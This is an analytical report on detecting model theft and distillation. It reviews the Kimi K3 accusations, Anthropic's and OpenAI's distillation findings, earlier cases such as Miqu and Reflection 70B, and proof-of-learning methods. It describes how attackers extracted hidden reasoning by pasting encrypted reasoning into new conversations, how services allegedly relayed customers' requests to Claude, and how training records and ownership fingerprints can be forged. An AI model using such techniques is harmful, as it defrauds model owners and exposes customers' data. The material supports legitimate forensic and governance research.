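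Nobody appears to have tried this in a theft investigation. The investigator would need the rival's model from before post-training, and would have to measure both models on the same text, which neither had seen in training. A rival could also have included another model's answers in its pretraining data. Companies rarely publish their losses, although OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026. An owner could always use its own losses.

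The pattern of a model's scores across tests may be more informative than their overall level. In Moonshot's results, K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 35. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. An unchanged copy of Fable 5 would have scored about the same as the original on both, unless differences in the test set-up affected the results. A heavily retrained copy, a distilled model or an independent model could each produce this pattern. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so Anthropic can check them directly.

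### Does a sudden jump say more?

A company that improves its own models usually produces a series of weaker ones first, while a thief can go straight from a poor model to an excellent one. An investigator can therefore compare a rival's new model with its previous model as well as with the owner's. The comparison with the previous model helps correct for long-standing errors in outsiders' estimates. If the rival has always had twice as many chips as outsiders thought, or has always used them twice as efficiently, its earlier models will also be more capable than its known computing power would explain. If only the new model is, the explanation must be something that changed after the earlier models were made.

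Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K2.6 before K3, and the last two each became the leading open-weight model on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 scored 57 on that index, compared with 51 for the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, and 60 for Fable 5. This was a large step, but Moonshot had also nearly tripled the total number of weights and more than tripled the number used per token.

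According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Even if K3 was in the same class, it was only about six months early. At sixfold progress a year, six months equals about 2.4 times the compute, which is within the error of even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates.

Three days after K3's release, Alibaba announced a preview of a model with 2.4 trillion weights, which it said was second only to Fable 5. If both companies' claims are right, a shared cause is more likely than two separate thefts. For example, both companies may have used the same published methods or distilled American models.

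A sudden jump in capability would be more suspicious if a company had never released a competent model, had no known research team, and could not name a new cluster or method to explain it. Even then, the company might have developed earlier versions privately or built on a public model. A company's first use of reinforcement learning for reasoning could also produce a real jump without much more pretraining.

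A steady rise in capability from release to release is only weak evidence of independent development. Distillation can produce this pattern if a company copies each new version of the same teacher. A thief can also imitate it by weakening the stolen model at first and releasing better versions over several months. Records of the smaller training runs behind each release would be harder to fabricate afterwards than the releases.

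## What evidence has been offered in public accusations, and did it hold?

Few public accusations have depended on the statistical tests described so far. Usually somebody notices a resemblance, and the dispute ends, if at all, when an insider confirms the accusation or outsiders examine the published weights. In the largest dispute to date, over Kimi K3, most of the evidence consists of records that only the accusers can see.

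### Earlier cases

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early Mistral customer had leaked the model. Mensch said it was a quantised and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had made by further training Llama 2.

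The users were right about where Miqu came from, but their evidence could not distinguish a leak from distillation, because training Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers might have produced a similar resemblance. Comparing weights would not have helped outsiders much either. The test by Zhu and colleagues links Miqu to Llama 2, but that link would exist either way, and only Mistral had the original file to compare with Miqu. Mensch's statement settled the matter because Mistral could check and had little reason to invent a leak.

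Reflection 70B, released in September 2024, is the best-known suspected relay. Matt Shumer, the head of a small American AI company, presented it as a version of Llama 3.1 that beat the leading models. People who ran the published weights got much worse results. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private service, which performed better.

Users then began to suspect that the private service was forwarding their prompts to Claude. It seemed to delete the word "Claude" from its replies. When users limited the length of the replies, the text also broke off at the same points as Claude's. Services count length in tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same limit cuts the same sentence at different points in different models. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later admitted that a software error had inflated some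 of the test scores but denied that the service had ever used Claude. The public weights showed that the released model was not as good as advertised. The evidence that the service had relayed prompts to Claude was good, but outsiders could not confirm it after the service changed.

Gordon reports that Cursor's Composer 2 was built with help from a Kimi model. Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, so the case raised a question of credit, not theft. Huawei's Pangu and Llama3-V also raised questions of credit, and in those cases anyone could compare the published weights.

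### The complaints before Kimi K3

American accusations of distillation by Chinese companies go back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API that year. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil frontier models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

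Anthropic published a more detailed accusation on 23 February. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic had noticed hundreds of coordinated accounts sending near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, which ordinary customers rarely do.

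Recognising a campaign was easier than finding out who ran it, because the requests came through resellers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used, and that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic did not publish any of these records, so readers have to trust both the data and Anthropic's interpretation.

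The MiniMax accusation came closest to being tested. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and said the timing fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can check the product plans but not the traffic. If Anthropic had given a third party a dated description of what it expected MiniMax to release, outsiders could have checked the prediction afterwards.

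Logs like these can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not necessarily that it trained a particular model on them. A company might buy access to test a competitor's model or to use it for writing software. The repetitive prompts make those explanations unlikely for most of the traffic, but they don't show how many of the answers were used to train which model.

The US government took up the complaint in April. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the alleged attack from 22 April to 5 June, and CyberScoop puts it at 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts.

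### Fifteen days

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and rumours quickly spread that it was a distilled model. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot AI executive, denied them, saying the improvement came from original changes to the architecture and not from copying existing models through distillation. This denial addresses the claim that K3 is essentially a copy, but a company could say the same if it had used Claude's answers for only part of the training. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had criticised K3, conceded that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

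The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. He said Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). But Chow reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious, saying that week that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

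The reply that attracted the most attention was that the dates left too little time. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 was released publicly on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, also doubted that the accusation fit the timing.

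However, 1 July was when Fable 5 returned after a suspension. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page dates the launch to 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice written for Claude that gives the same dates.

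| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it | 34 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores it | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 | 0 |

Moonshot could therefore have collected answers for about three days in June and then had almost five weeks to use them. Anthropic later counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot would have collected about 750,000 answers in three days. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $75,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens.

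Five weeks is far too short to pretrain and fully post-train a model of K3's size, but it is probably long enough to add a new set of worked examples near the end of training. Olmo 3's whole post-training took about nine days, although that model is much smaller. The published weights might also include slightly more training than the version that went on sale, since Moonshot did not expect to release them until 27 July.

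The dates therefore rule out the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but Fable 5's answers could still have improved it. The dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models, which had been on sale for months. Xian's reply was effective against Kratsios because Kratsios had named the one model for which the timing was tight.

China's Ministry of Commerce made the same point about the short interval between releases. It said that the accusations lacked evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice is common in both countries. The argument that distillation is common defends the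 practice but doesn't show that Chinese companies didn't do it.

### Do the joint advisory's dates fit?

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in more definite terms. Their advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, and from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train K2. It lists 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used and the skills Moonshot wanted from them, such as software engineering and mathematics. It gives no account records or request dates for Moonshot and does not explain how the agencies know what K3 was trained on.

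The agencies say DeepSeek used the twelve models on the advisory's list "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Readers can check at least this part of the advisory, and the table compares that period with the models' release dates.

| Models on the DeepSeek list | Released | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 | February and May 2025 | Yes |
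| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Only just |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The two remaining names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", were never official product names. They may refer to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Three of the twelve models came out too late for the stated period. The original V3 and the original R1 (January 2025) came out before all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until the end of 2025, so the agencies may have named the right models but the wrong period.

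The advisory's claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax distilled in late 2025 to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of a later version of M2. The dates for StepFun, another Chinese developer, are consistent. The newest model listed for StepFun, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and the agencies put StepFun's activity between late 2025 and early 2026.

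Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use under a permissive licence. Nobody needs a fraudulent account to train on its answers, so it doesn't belong in a list of malicious distillation without some explanation.

These errors look more like careless editing than fabrication, and they don't contradict the main accusation that the companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale. But they appear in the part of the advisory that outsiders can check, which is a reason to be less confident about the details outsiders can't check, such as the claim about Fable 5 and K3.

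China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since February. Four of them, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already faced such accusations from Anthropic or OpenAI. The others are Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic again says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible.

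| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning for training Qwen |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Relayed customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Relayed some customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
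| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

SenseTime allegedly bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company to record customers' prompts and the American models' responses.

The Alibaba figure of 151 million exchanges is compatible with the one from June. The earlier campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held from 1 May to 5 June, 23 million of the 151 million came in that period and the other 128 million in the following eight weeks, at about 2.3 million a day. That average is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic gave a figure of 25,000 accounts in June, while the September report describes two main pools and gives a size only for the first, nearly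 5,000 accounts.

The report also shows why outsiders might question the attribution. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve many organisations. Its February report described a reseller that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An investigator who attributed all of a pool's traffic to its largest user would overstate that company's total. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the shared traffic.

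The content of the requests could explain how Anthropic can say that the material went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which traffic counts alone would not show. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to develop its training infrastructure. A company that asks Claude to debug its training code may reveal what it is training and on what data. Anthropic has not published such requests.

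The report gives little support to the government's claim about Fable 5. Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributes to the Chinese companies targeted its Opus models, and that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable.

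This doesn't refute the advisory. The agencies may have learned about Fable 5 from intelligence sources or a cloud provider, and Anthropic may have left some cases out. Moonshot could also have bought other people's conversations with Fable 5. But Anthropic was best placed to confirm the claim, and it didn't do so in the long report on Moonshot it published the same month. The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is considerably stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable 5.

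### The alleged relays

Anthropic accuses two of the companies of selling Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded some requests for Kimi models to Claude without telling customers, then showed them Claude's replies. In one ten-day period, Moonshot reportedly relayed almost 300,000 requests, mostly to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

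DeepSeek's alleged relay was more selective. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text showing that a customer was using a programming tool made for other models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of those customers' requests to Opus. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own model and sent their conversations to Claude separately.

A relay could have made commercial sense even though Claude generally costs more than the models it would have replaced. The fraudulent accounts often used stolen payment cards and API keys, so the requests may have cost little. A relay also provides realistic questions from paying customers, which are valuable for training. Moonshot's shortage of computing power in July was another possible motive. These motives make the allegation more plausible but are not evidence for it.

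Anthropic supports the allegation with examples of what customers sent. One customer, who it believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords. An IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency, who thought the model was DeepSeek's, exposed the login details of a government database. People are unlikely to send such material knowingly to an American company, so the requests probably did reach Claude without the customers' knowledge. But a reseller between the customers and Moonshot could have redirected the requests to Claude, so Anthropic would have to show that they passed through Moonshot's own systems.

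The public replies don't address this. Moonshot's July denial came before the report and was about how it had trained K3. On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry reportedly responded by defending distillation in general.

A customer that kept the text of a long, unusual document it sent to Kimi in June could help check the claim. Anthropic could search its logs for the same text, and a record of the connection would show whether the customer had sent it to Moonshot directly or through a reseller. A new test might find nothing, because Anthropic has blocked the accounts it identified. For DeepSeek, an investigator would also need to send the request from one of the programming tools that allegedly triggered the relay, because an ordinary chat would be handled normally.

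If the relays happened, someone who asked Kimi for its name through Moonshot's service and got the reply "Claude" might have been talking to Claude. That could explain some of the answers that observers took as signs of distillation, and why those answers suddenly stopped a few days later. It does not explain the dated Claude identifiers that K3 gave, which the real Claude models don't use for themselves. Before drawing conclusions about K3's training, researchers should repeat the naming and style tests by running its published weights on their own computers, where no relay is possible. They should also repeat any benchmarks measured through Moonshot's service if a relay was active at the time.

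### OpenAI's accusation

On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts of the same kind from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

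OpenAI's service returns a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, so that the model can pick up where it left off. The operators copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text, so they never had to break the encryption. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek doing the same thing to Claude. "Stolen Thoughts", by Panfilov and colleagues, showed publicly that such extraction was possible. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the method worked, but they can't be sure who used it.

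The evidence for Moonshot's involvement is thin. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

The September accusation is evidence that somebody was trying to extract OpenAI's reasoning, but not that K3 had already learned from it. The busiest days came more than a week after Moonshot released K3, so most of this material could have been useful only for later versions. The campaign averaged four prompts per user and was tiny compared with the millions of exchanges that Anthropic reports. OpenAI may have caught it early, or counted only the prompts that plainly tried to extract reasoning. Either way, Brockman's caution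 in July seems justified.

On 20 November, OpenAI followed up with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes how the company defends its models by training them to resist extraction, detecting coordinated campaigns and banning accounts.

### What outsiders can check

The evidence in the K3 dispute is of five kinds, and the most specific kinds are the least open to outside checks.

| Evidence | Examples | Who can check it |
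|---|---|---|
| Account logs | Numbers of exchanges, repeated prompts, attempts to extract reasoning | The company that received the requests |
| Network and payment data | IP addresses, request details, shared payment methods | That company, and partly its cloud providers and other AI companies |
| Intelligence | The claim that Fable 5 data went into K3 | The agencies |
| Model tests | K3 calling itself Claude, or continuing in Opus's style | Anyone with access to the models |
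| Public dates | When each company released its models | Anyone |

The tests that anyone can run, including those by Panfilov and colleagues, are consistent with the accusation that K3 learned from Claude, but do not prove it. Anthropic's watermark came too late to help with K3.

The private records could be much stronger evidence. A request that contains a Moonshot employee's details and asks Claude to write out its reasoning for a training set would be hard to explain innocently. Companies have good reasons to keep such records private, since publishing them would expose customers' data and help distillers avoid detection. They could still let an independent auditor check whether the records support the attribution, but none of the accusers has announced such a review.

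Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns in its February report to argue for stricter export controls on chips. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' figures, though they don't make the figures false. Moonshot has an equally strong interest in denying the accusations.

The accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies may not be independent, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the government's investigation, and the agencies may have relied on the companies' data. The companies also share information about attacks with each other. If all of them started from the same list of suspicious accounts, an error in that list would appear in every accusation.

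### Did anyone allege stolen weights?

These accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies describe a company sending requests to Claude and keeping the answers. None of them alleges that a company obtained the weights of an American frontier model, although the language often suggests it. Kratsios spoke of stealing American technology, and Shen quotes the US Under Secretary of State, Jacob Helberg, as calling Moonshot's conduct "a heist". The News International wrote of "stealing and secretly copying" Fable 5.

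The details in the accusations suggest that weights were not stolen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Anthropic says it saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not on general sale. A company with a model's stolen weights could run the model itself and read all its reasoning, so it would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts to question the model or tricks to recover its hidden reasoning. Moonshot's alleged traffic to Opus is therefore evidence that it did not have Opus's weights at the time, though it is weak evidence about whether Moonshot had another model's weights.

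Miqu is the only case described here in which weights left a company without its permission. The model was old, it was leaked by a customer rather than stolen in a break-in, and anyone could inspect the copy. None of these public accusations has yet shown whether an owner could prove that a rival was secretly running its stolen frontier model behind a closed service.

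## How could an accused laboratory show that it trained the model itself?

A company that trained its own model has records of the training run, which no accuser can produce. A thief who took only the finished weights would have to invent such records. An innocent company therefore needs records that are hard to forge and a way to show them without revealing its methods.

### What a training run leaves behind

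Training a large model leaves many records. The developer saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash, and logs the loss, or prediction error, as it falls. It also has the code, the random seeds, the training data and the order in which it fed that data to the model. It has usually done smaller trial runs too, some of which failed. The cluster's management software logs which chips were busy and when, and a cloud provider may hold matching bills.

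Some of these records are easier to fake than others. Anyone can draw a plausible loss curve. Bills from an outside company are harder to fake, but they show only that the chips were running, not what they computed. Records of failed runs can be persuasive because they should match code changes and staff messages from the same time. Checkpoints are especially useful because someone else can repeat the training between one checkpoint and the next.

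*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a record of the data, code, settings, seeds, chip type and running times. The record includes a hash of the finished model, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer can sign a false record.

Records may be missing for innocent reasons. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a developer that expected no dispute might have deleted most of its checkpoints.

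### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned checkpoints into a formal test. It works as follows.

1. The developer generates random starting weights and records the method it used.
2. During training, it saves the weights every *k* steps. For each step, it records which examples the model saw, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.
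3. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and dates it.
4. The verifier runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random.
5. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps on the recorded examples, and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the record fails.
6. The verifier repeats this for the largest changes in each pass through the data, because a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

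The tolerance is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, or even when repeated on the same chip. Jia and colleagues measured this with two image classifiers. For the smaller one, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the final weights differed from the original ones by about 95% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training, because retraining the whole model can't be expected to give the same weights.

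A thief's simplest lie is to train the stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The test of the starting weights exposes this lie. In the experiments, weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps in one network and one step in the other, when both were still barely better than guessing. A developer that started from someone else's model must also supply a record for that model, and so on back to a random start. This could be a problem for an honest company that built on a public model whose maker released only the final weights.

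### Forged records and the replies

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) disputed this with a forgery that invents checkpoints and alters the training examples until they seem to lead from one checkpoint to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, both of which the verifier can refuse. They then found two attacks that needed less computation and worked against the original test.

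In one attack, the thief draws a straight line from random weights to the stolen weights and presents points along it as checkpoints. The thief also claims to have used a learning rate of almost zero, so the weights hardly move when the verifier repeats the training from one of these checkpoints. They pass if they end up within a set tolerance of the next checkpoint. If the line has a length of 1 and the thief invents 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, the weights end up about 0.001 from the next one, well within a tolerance of 0.008. Inventing each checkpoint takes less computation than running the model once.

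The other attack exploits a verifier that checks only the largest updates. In each pass through the data, the thief makes five large, genuine updates and invents the rest, so a verifier that checks the five largest never checks a false one. Checking updates at random would probably expose the forgery, since most of the record is false.

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. If *g* is the recorded change in the weights and *g′* is the change the verifier gets, the step passes only if

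|*g* − *g′*| < the smaller of |*g*| and |*g′*|.

In the straight-line example, *g* is 0.001 and *g′* is almost zero. The difference is about 0.001, far more than the smaller of the two, so the step fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop every other attack, because nobody knows whether constructing a valid path to the final weights takes less computation for someone who already has them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proof-of-learning that works at scale and resists forgery as an unsolved problem.

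Evidence of training is also harder to forge if the laboratory deposited a hash of each checkpoint with a third party during the run. A thief who steals a model in June can't have deposited hashes of the checkpoints leading to it in April. But a thief who already has the weights could invent a whole run and deposit its hashes on a believable schedule, so a verifier would still have to recompute some of the training steps.

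### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that prevents a forger from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and uses the result as the random seed for both the weights and the order. Changing one character of the data would make both completely different. The chosen number has about four billion possible values, far too few for a thief to find starting weights close to the stolen ones by trial and error.

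The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint remembers the examples that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training example.

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.00 and a passage's loss falls from 2.98 at one checkpoint to 2.90 at the next, its memorisation (the gap between its loss and the average) rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Over many passages, the largest rise should come at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on them. Checkpoints faked by linear interpolation don't show this pattern.

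They tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on public Pythia checkpoints with up to a billion. Testing 1% of the examples would take about 1.3% of the computation used for training. They also simulated a developer who joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, as a thief might do to give stolen weights a false history. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before the join.

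Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% of programming code to one segment, the memorisation test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong. A modest addition to only a few segments would escape detection. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the developer can't hash it in advance.

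### Certificates made during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that collects the evidence while the model trains. At every step, it records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after the update. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to matter.

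Random checks are more likely to catch a developer who spreads undeclared data across more training updates. If checking a false update always exposes it, and 1% of updates are checked, a developer with 100 false updates would escape detection about 37% of the time, while one with 500 would escape less than 1% of the time.

The practical version runs on the developer's own computers and relies on a deliberately obscured program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or modify. That assumption may be reasonable for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a well-funded thief would have a strong reason to break the program. They also describe a slower version that relies on cryptographic proof instead. Neither version can help a company that has already trained its model without using one.

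Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trust, because they convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. In principle, a laboratory could prove every training step while keeping its weights and data secret, but this would take far too much computation for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image network. At that rate, a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months to prove.

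Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove how well the finished model performs. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. This takes much less computation, but a stolen copy would pass as easily as the original.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | Does it check where the weights came from? |
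|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | None; image classifiers only | Storing checkpoints and repeating selected steps | Yes, but vulnerable to forgery in its original form |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | Yes, except for reinforcement learning |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Yes, if the developer can't tamper with the software |
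| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | No |

Proofs for fine-tuning are more practical, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because developers can keep the large base model fixed and train only a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs with records of the permitted datasets. But a proof of how an accused company trained the add-on would not show where it got the base model.

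### What a genuine record proves

A genuine training record that runs from random weights to the finished model rules out a stolen starting point. It is stronger evidence than a failure to find matching weights, because a thief might have disguised the weights so that the comparison missed them. But the record covers only one model, so the laboratory would also have to show that its service runs that model and does not relay requests to another.

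The same training record doesn't rule out distillation, since a student model trained from random weights also has a genuine history. To rule it out, an inspector would have to examine the training data, including the post-training data, where a rival model's answers are especially likely to appear. Verification is also weakest in the post-training stage, because that stage often includes reinforcement learning.

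A dishonest company could hide that it trained on the rival's answers by presenting a false list of training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forged logs that replace some training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. Choi and colleagues say that fixing the order of the data in advance prevents such forgeries. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using proof-of-learning to check that a developer used only an approved dataset, but notes that checking every step would require repeating the whole training run.

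Even a complete and honest list doesn't show who wrote each text. An inspector could search the data for answers that appear in the accuser's logs, though this would miss any the company had reworded. If a model generated the text, the inspector should ask which model it was and who ran it. If the company bought the answers from the accuser's service, there should be accounts and bills. If the company generated them on its own chips with a model it can't show the inspector, it may have distilled a stolen copy. In that case, a genuine training record for the model trained on those answers would not clear the company of theft.

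### False claims of ownership

An accuser can be dishonest too. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to construct a fingerprint that matches unrelated models by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

Suppose the accuser changes a picture of a cat very slightly until its own model calls it a lorry. The same change often fools other models trained on similar pictures. The accuser registers 100 such pictures as its model's fingerprint. A rival later releases a model it trained independently, which also gives 80 of the 100 wrong answers, and the accuser presents this as proof of copying.

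To make a false claim, the accuser needs training data similar to the rival's but no access to the rival's model. Requiring the fingerprint to be registered in advance therefore doesn't prevent the attack. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser registered it with a secure timestamp before the rival's model existed. Their false claims worked against all the well-known schemes they tested, including when the accused model was Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

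Advance registration still stops an accuser from choosing the inputs after querying the suspect model. To prevent both abuses, a neutral tester should also run the registered fingerprint on several models known to be unrelated to the accuser's. In the example, if those models give 75 to 85 of the same wrong answers, the rival's 80 isn't evidence that its model came from the accuser's. An accuser who doesn't know the rival's model would struggle to design a fingerprint that matches that model but not other independent ones.

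In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the judge uses fingerprints that it made honestly itself to set one threshold for all claims beforehand. It doesn't make this check on the accuser's actual fingerprint. The tester should choose the comparison models, which should be about as capable as the rival's model and trained on similar data. They should include any public model that the rival built on.

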